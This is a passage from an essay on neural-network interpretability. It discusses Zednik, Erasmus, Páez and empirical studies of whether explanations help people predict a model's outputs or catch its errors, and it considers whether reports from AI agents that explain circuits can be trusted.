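| Clerk who enters applications | Which way round to type a date of birth | What does the system do? |
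| Employee who decides on loans | That an output of 0.794 means a high risk | Why does it do that? |
| Applicant | Which personal circumstances counted | Why? |
| Regulator | Whether a foreign place of birth raises the risk | Why? |
| Engineer | Which steps lead from input to output, and on which hardware | How, and where? |

In this scheme, a "why" question concerns which facts about the world the output tracks. People can often answer it by "looking out" at applicants and their lives, without examining the network's internals. Zednik therefore thinks there are many black box problems, not just one.

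P's question is a "how" question, the kind that Zednik mostly assigns to engineers. One of Zednik's examples of an answer comes from Hupkes and colleagues, who studied networks that read sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network could finish each bracket before using it, and would then hold −1 after reading the 3. Or it could keep a running total, flipping the signs as it goes, and would then hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The researchers trained small extra networks to read the total from the hidden units, and the results fitted the running total better. They could test for it only because they had thought of both procedures beforehand.

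The table's pairing of people with questions is slightly too strict. A regulator who suspects that a network infers birthplace from postcode and other inputs may need to find out how the network combines those inputs. Zednik seems to accept this, since the paper's conclusion lists examiners among those who ask how a system works.

### Explainable but not understood

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that writers on AI confuse explaining a network with understanding it. They hold that every network is explainable, however complex. They apply four existing accounts of scientific explanation. The easiest to state is Carl Hempel's, in which explaining an event means deducing it from at least one law and the facts of the case. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract steel and someone has brought a magnet close. Adding friction,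 distances and more detailed laws makes the deduction harder to follow, but it is still a deduction and therefore an explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues say the same of a network with 18 layers that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. The classification follows from a list of all the network's weights and connections and the numbers for one image. Hardly anyone would understand the list, but they think a person can explain something without understanding it. Understanding requires an explanation but also depends on the person, so "what is understandable to Sally might not be to John".

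They define *interpretation* as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. It can work by *approximation*, where the new explanation uses a simpler function whose outputs are close to the network's, as the loan tree's are. It can also work by *isomorphism*, where the new explanation is exactly equivalent to the old one but more familiar, as when "fold ten times" replaces the table of 1,024 pieces. Either kind can be local, meaning that it holds for only some inputs. If a network has learned to remove minus signs, so that −3 and 3 both give 3, a person who cares only about positive inputs can use the rule "the output equals the input".

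Erasmus and colleagues warn that equivalence does not preserve understanding, just as a person who understands an English sentence may not understand its translation. Schlüter's tree, for example, is exact, but nobody could take in its 81,803 nodes. Erasmus and colleagues also warn against assuming that only simple or linear models are understandable, since what people can understand depends on who they are. They admit that their account leaves a large gap, because it does not settle what makes an explanation understandable, and nobody can say whether an interpretation has succeeded without deciding that first.

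### Páez's reply

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez calls the claim that networks are always explainable "either trivial or false". The claim is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, since every output has one. Páez considers it false if an explanation must be a true account that somebody can give, because people can't always give one. A list of one network's weights doesn't meet Hempel's requirement that laws be general, because it is a collection of particular facts. Páez adds that nobody can verify which weights are at work in the hidden layers, because many different settings would predict equally well.

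The point about laws is fair, but the point about weights isn't, because anyone who has the file can look up the weights, even if the training data would have allowed different ones. Zednik remarks that developers usually have these values and are often the first to ask for a further explanation. Páez also holds that talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy, since the process is mathematical. That is hard to reconcile with experiments in which researchers delete a frequency and the network then fails.

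The disagreement is largely about the word "explanation", which Páez would like to drop in favour of "understandable AI". Both sides think that a complete list of weights doesn't help most people understand a network, and that what would help depends on who they are. In an earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez points out that novices in an ordinary science such as physics are expected to become experts eventually, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer who uses a network to become a computer scientist.

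Páez measures understanding by successful use, which fills the gap that Erasmus and colleagues left. The philosopher Henk de Regt describes a student who, asked why the planet is warming, correctly answers "because of the increase of CO2". The student knows the cause but may not understand the warming. Someone who understands it can connect CO2 to warming through the greenhouse effect, and so can say what would happen if things were different. There is no single test of this ability. Repairing a system, improving it or finding a way to cheat it would all count.

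This proposal has the advantage that researchers can test it by experiment. In one study that Páez cites, van der Waa and colleagues gave some people rules that described a system's advice, and others examples of how the advice would have changed in a different situation. The rules helped people identify which factor had decided a case, but did not help them predict the advice in new cases. The examples helped with neither task.

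### A clear formula and a strange flat

The best-known experiments of this sort used a linear formula, which is much simpler than a network. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to price flats in New York with the formula's help. The first of their four experiments had 1,250 participants. The formula had either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. Participants given a formula all saw the same flats and, for nearly every flat, the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. A further group had no formula.

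After ten practice flats, participants guessed the price the formula would give for each of twelve new ones, then saw its answer and estimated the price themselves. Their guesses about the formula were off by an average of $132,000 when they could see two weights, between $206,000 and $239,000 when the weights were hidden, and $261,000 when they could see eight. Seeing two weights therefore helped people predict the formula, but seeing eight made their predictions worse than seeing none.

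The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was much too high. The researchers had expected people who could see the weights to notice this more easily, but those people stayed closer to the formula's price than people who could not see the weights. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and typical American prices, gave the same result.

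In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the formula, and the difference did not appear. In the fourth it came back, except among people who saw a message pointing out that the flat was unusual. So the results do not show that clear formulas make people gullible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the details of the formula distracted people from the details of the flat. This matters for P because a person can get better at predicting a system and worse at catching its mistakes, and an experimenter who tests only prediction may miss the harm.

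### Right predictions, wrong rule

More recent work gives another reason not to rely on prediction alone. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into classes A and B. Coloured bands, like those of a heat map, marked the part of each graph that had supposedly determined its class. The researchers had invented the classification rule, so they could set how closely the bands matched it, at 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

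People did worse with bands that were 70 or 55 per cent accurate than with perfect ones, but no worse at 55 per cent than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Less accurate bands reduced the number of people who caught on, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect bands, only some participants predicted much better than chance. So a research team can't assume that raising the faithfulness of its heat maps from 85 to 100 per cent will help anyone understand more.

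Some participants predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it was using. In van der Waa's study, people had identified the decisive factor without being able to predict what the system would do. People can therefore have either ability without the other, which is a problem for any proposal to measure understanding by only one of them. P needs both, because P wants to say how N works as well as what it will do. Asking people whether they understand is no substitute for testing them. In the study by Baer and colleagues, people's self-ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the bands were perfect.

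*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests a broader set of tests, in which people see an explanation and then predict the network's behaviour on new inputs, find the cause of its errors, and propose repairs. The review adds that it matters who takes the tests, because specialists may understand an explanation that baffles doctors or bankers, and vice versa.

The scoring also needs care. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) includes a user study of networks that identify birds. A participant's prediction is correct if it matches the network's choice of species, even if that choice is wrong. Someone who names the right bird when the network names the wrong one knows about birds but has failed to predict the network. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people before and after they see an explanation, which separates what the explanation taught them from what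 they could already guess.

### Machines as test readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use AI systems in place of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains one network to predict a second network's behavior from the second network's explanations, and uses the improvement in its predictions to estimate how useful the explanations would be to humans.

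Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, give reasons to distrust such estimates when a large language model acts as the reader. They chose test texts so that the network was right about half of them and wrong about the rest. A reader that ignored the network and always gave the correct answer would therefore match it 50 per cent of the time. On several sets of texts, language models matched the network more than 70 per cent of the time after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the categories. They must therefore have shared at least two in five of the network's mistakes without having learned anything about it.

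Explanations then made little difference. One task was to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart by their biographies. An explanation that linked dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" scored exactly the same as one that did little more than distinguish dentists from professors.

Poché and colleagues hid the category names behind labels such as "Class 0" to force the language model to read the explanations. But a sham explanation that revealed only which name belonged to which label beat all the real ones. Explanations did help more on harder tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, so language models have some value as stand-ins for people. They are still poor evidence about people, because a person without the model's background knowledge might depend on the explanation entirely.

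### When an AI system does the reading

AI systems can also build the model. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave AI agents parts of networks to explain. An agent observes a component, guesses what it does, tests the guess by intervening, and repeats until it can write an explanation. The agents produced useful explanations on 84 partly artificial circuits with 163 labelled components, and the method also worked on a circuit for arithmetic in an ordinary language network. The researchers call the agents promising but say reliable validation "remains the key obstacle".

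Suppose such an agent studies the bank's network and reports to P. If it gives P a model as short as "fold ten times", P can apply the model to new inputs, predict what deleting a layer would do, and test the prediction. The network is then transparent to P even though P did not find the model, just as a theorem can be clear to someone who could never have discovered it. But if the agent reports only that the network does not discriminate, P, like de Regt's student, has a correct answer but no idea what would follow if things were different.

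P could keep asking the agent, which raises a difficulty for the idea of understanding as use. Petri Ylikoski, whom Páez quotes with approval, says that the ability to answer correctly may rest on anything "as long as the performance is correct". Taken literally, this would mean that P understands a network just by passing every question on to an AI system. That can't be right, since the student could do as well by phoning a climatologist. It would be fairer to take the agent away and then ask P something new. P could keep a calculator, which only carries out steps that P has chosen, although it won't always be clear whether a tool is acting as a calculator or an adviser.

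A report taken on trust can still be worth having. Zednik suggests that society may have to rely on something like expert witnesses to protect people who cannot learn the relevant facts themselves. An applicant whose case depends on a good expert's evidence may get justice even though the network remains just as opaque to them.

It is less clear whether an AI system can fill that role. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) stresses that opacity is relative to whoever is responsible for a decision, and that modern states have long managed such ignorance with audits, courts and specialists. In a comment on the essay, Kenny Easwaran compares relying on language models with relying on human experts, and Schliesser agrees that the opacity is of the same kind. Another commenter objects that people who use language models tend to skip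 the training period and peer review that they would demand of a human.

The objection is a good one. Schliesser also notes that language models have no insight into their own workings, so P cannot find out how N works by asking N. An agent that reads N is a second system that nobody fully understands. When something goes wrong, investigators may be unable to reconstruct why the agent said what it did, and they have nothing like an aircraft's flight recorder.

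P can get some protection by asking the agent for predictions instead of assurances. The agent could state in advance how 50 applicants' scores will change if a certain unit is held at zero, and an independent engineer could run the test. Khan and colleagues had labels to compare the agents' answers with, but a network produced by ordinary training has none, so P would have to rely on tests like this. If the agent kept passing them, P would have good grounds to believe its report but would still not understand the steps.

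The same situation arises in mathematics with the four-colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Its proof relies on a computer for more steps than anyone can keep in mind. Erasmus and colleagues use it as an example of an explanation that still needs interpreting, in this case by finding a shorter deduction. An AI agent could also search for a shorter deduction, and P would do better to ask it for that than for a verdict.
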